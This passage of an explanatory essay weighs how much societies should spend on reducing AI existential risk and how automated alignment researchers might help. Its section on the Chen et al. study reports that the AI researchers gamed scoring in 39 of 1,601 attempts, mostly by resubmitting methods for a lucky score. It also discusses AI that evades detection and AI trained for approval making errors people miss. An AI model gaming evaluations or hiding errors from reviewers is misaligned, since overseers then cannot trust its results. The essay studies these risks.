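The main case shows the problem. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Few people would accept that trade, yet the model's recommended spending is more than a year and a half of GDP. Jones's simpler calculation in the introduction avoids this mistake because it spreads the $100,000 over the years in which people would pay it.

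Counting all ten years of lost income affects the model in the same way as dividing the risk by ten. The answer of 15.8% then applies to a risk of 10%, and 8.3% applies to a risk of 5%. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the best amount at a risk of 1% is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, but stays above zero because it assumes that the first dollars achieve much more.

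The case for very large spending therefore depends on the risk being higher than Jones's 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question, though those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years.

### Altruism and its critics

A 2026 extension of the model adds the value people place on strangers' lives, inferred from what their governments spend on life-saving foreign aid. This raises the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. Even slight altruism has a large effect because preventing extinction protects everyone. There are about 23 people in other countries for every American, so if Americans valued each foreigner's life at only 5% of their own, the value at stake would roughly double. The extension starts from the same 1.8%, so it has the same problem with units.

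Other economists have reached similar conclusions using different arguments. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the welfare of distant generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". In their main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, but a planner acting for everyone would still refuse to develop it if the one-off chance of extinction were above 0.28%.

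Critics have questioned nearly every input. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that surveys of AI researchers give reliable probabilities, because people judge rare events badly and can be swayed by a question's wording. He also asks what the investment would consist of, since the dangers of AI and the remedies are both less clear than they were with Covid-19, when people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were preventing. He notes that uncertainty could also justify spending more, if society prefers to plan for the worst plausible case.

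Another objection is that governments don't behave as if they valued lives this way. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence cut the chance of a strike devastating the United States over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies.

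Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries can also leave the expense to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. These are good reasons to expect governments to spend less than Jones recommends, but weaker reasons to think they should, since the asteroid budget may be too small.

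A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. That is a strong argument for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but the $10 million figure measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, not the lowest cost of saving a life.

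### Rules of thumb

The best-known spending target dates from 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The target is based on the judgement of people who know the technology well, not on an estimate of what the extra research would achieve. It is also broader than a target for safety research because it includes ethical use.

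The table converts the proposals to dollars, using an American GDP of $29 trillion and the earlier assumption that the leading AI developers spend $45 billion a year on research computing.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's quick estimate, 1.8% of GDP | $520 billion | Official values of life, with guesses for risk and effectiveness |
| The same estimate with consistent units, 0.18% of GDP | $52 billion | As above |
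| A third of AI research budgets | $15 billion | Expert judgement |
| Hansen and Gee's 5% to 15% of development spending | $2.3 billion to $6.8 billion | Judgement, based on past failures to study hazards |

Charities expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Jones's $520 billion would be more than 11 times what developers are assumed to spend on research, so most of it couldn't go to research. Slowing AI down would also count as spending in his sense, because people would give up income for safety, as they did during the pandemic. Lashkari argues that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast companies develop AI.

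Computing power for safety research has to come from some other use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use set percentages of their computing power for outside customers and for safety research, leaving the rest for capability. Gan models whether the computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, which uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's earlier one, capability research starts with 50% of the total and customers with 45%.

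Suppose safety work takes computing power from customers, mostly early on, and they lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the scenario. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Doing this work early helps because the knowledge it produces reduces every later risk.

Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of computing power for safety research if it uses more than about 64% of the total. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading AI company devoted at least 73% of its computing spending to work other than serving paying customers, which would favour taking the computing power from capability research. But these results depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, and a regulator enforcing a minimum share for safety research would find it hard to distinguish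 from capability research.

### People, chips and access

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can turn into useful research in a given time. In AI safety, the tightest limit may be the number of people who choose grants. A former grantmaker roughly estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide do the main work of investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If charities give $1.85 billion in 2026, each of those people will direct an average of $31 million to $62 million. With the same number of people, the average for 2025 would have been $8 million to $17 million each.

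The grantmaker had seen promising proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly so staff could look for new projects themselves. This suggests money was not the main limit, although the grantmaker was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers.

Training researchers takes time too. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student-run project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 at a time. It accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. The low acceptance rate suggests that many people want to do the work, but they need experienced researchers to supervise them.

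Meeting the one-third target could require far more safety researchers than the field has. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, $15 billion would pay for 15,000 of them. Starting from McAleese's estimate of 600 technical specialists and growing by 50% a year, the field would need almost eight years to reach that number. Companies could reach it sooner by moving capability researchers to safety, which would also slow capability research.

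Some safety projects could spend a lot of money without hiring many more people. AI Futures Project notes that some need large amounts of computing power, either for experiments or for monitoring AI systems in use. But money doesn't guarantee access to chips inside a company, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. Outside researchers also can't buy early versions of the most capable models if the developers won't share them.

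There is little direct evidence of how quickly returns diminish. Jones assumes that each extra year of GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, but he didn't measure that pattern in any research field. If grantmakers are leaving good proposals unfunded, the next $100 million could probably do some good, but we can't infer much from that about the next $10 billion, which would have to pay for projects that nobody has proposed yet.

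If current safety research can't help at any budget, then the removable risk in Jones's model is zero, and so is the best amount to spend on that research. Safety research could even do harm if it convinced people that a dangerous system was safe.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems could relieve the shortage of people by doing some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that tried to fix ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattery, inventing facts, leaking private information and giving harmful answers when users try to trick the model.

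For each fault, AI agents first reviewed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and posted the results for the others to build on. Another AI system read the code to check that the method didn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

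Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five safety tests. This mean multiplies the results together, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one safety test hidden from the automated researchers to see whether the improvements carried over to it.

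The leading method improved the hidden test score for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the faults in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

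The comparison favours the automated researchers because they could learn from every result, while the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The winning automated score was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which made the target easy to beat. The study is much better evidence that automated researchers can find useful methods cheaply than that they are better researchers than people.

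Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip that trained the model. At those rates, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of automated work. If the automated hours are useful, funders could spend far more without waiting for more people to train as researchers.

In a further test, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version reached 65% on a combined test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This test is closer to the real problem of making a strong model safe, but the early version had already received some safety training. Few researchers outside Anthropic could have run this experiment.

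Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the AI resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method, but they warn that an AI trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

The study's most important limit is that somebody had already defined the faults and built tests for them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such tests. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a dangerous situation to see whether it acts safely, so they have to judge this from safer experiments. People often get these judgments wrong, and an AI trained to win their approval may make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

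More studies don't make a conclusion more reliable if they all share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.0006% (0.3^10). If they are wrong only when an assumption they all share is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 30%. Automated researchers are more likely than human researchers to share errors because many of them are copies of the same model. They could also produce more papers than people have time to check.

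Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, want researchers to test AI systems on completed projects with known answers, and to find better ways to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. They don't conclude that automated research is useless.

### When automation speeds up both sides

AI is already speeding up other research too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and this share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report by the American think tank IFP, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but much less certainty about how much this will speed up improvements in capability.

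If automation speeds up safety and capability research equally, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a company does 10 units of safety research and 100 units of capability research a year. If both become five times faster, it does 50 and 500, so the ratio is still 10%. If its AI becomes dangerous after another 400 units of capability research, that happens in less than ten months instead of four years. The company will have done 40 units of safety research by then in either case, but governments and the public will have much less time to prepare if research is automated.

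The ratio of safety to capability research would fall if people had to check more of the safety work than of the capability work. Suppose AI does 80% of safety research and 95% of capability research ten times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. Safety research then becomes about 3.6 times faster and capability research 6.9 times faster, so the ratio falls from 10% to 5.2%. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this: capability researchers can usually measure success directly, run another experiment and improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when AI agents work for days, which would slow safety experiments.

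A shortage of chips could instead favor safety. If capability researchers already have more ideas than they can test, automation might only double their speed, while safety research that is short of people but needs less computing might become five times faster. That would raise the ratio from 10% to 25%. But companies decide who gets the chips. If they gave nearly all of them to automated capability researchers, safety researchers could have plenty of cheap AI help and still be unable to run their experiments.
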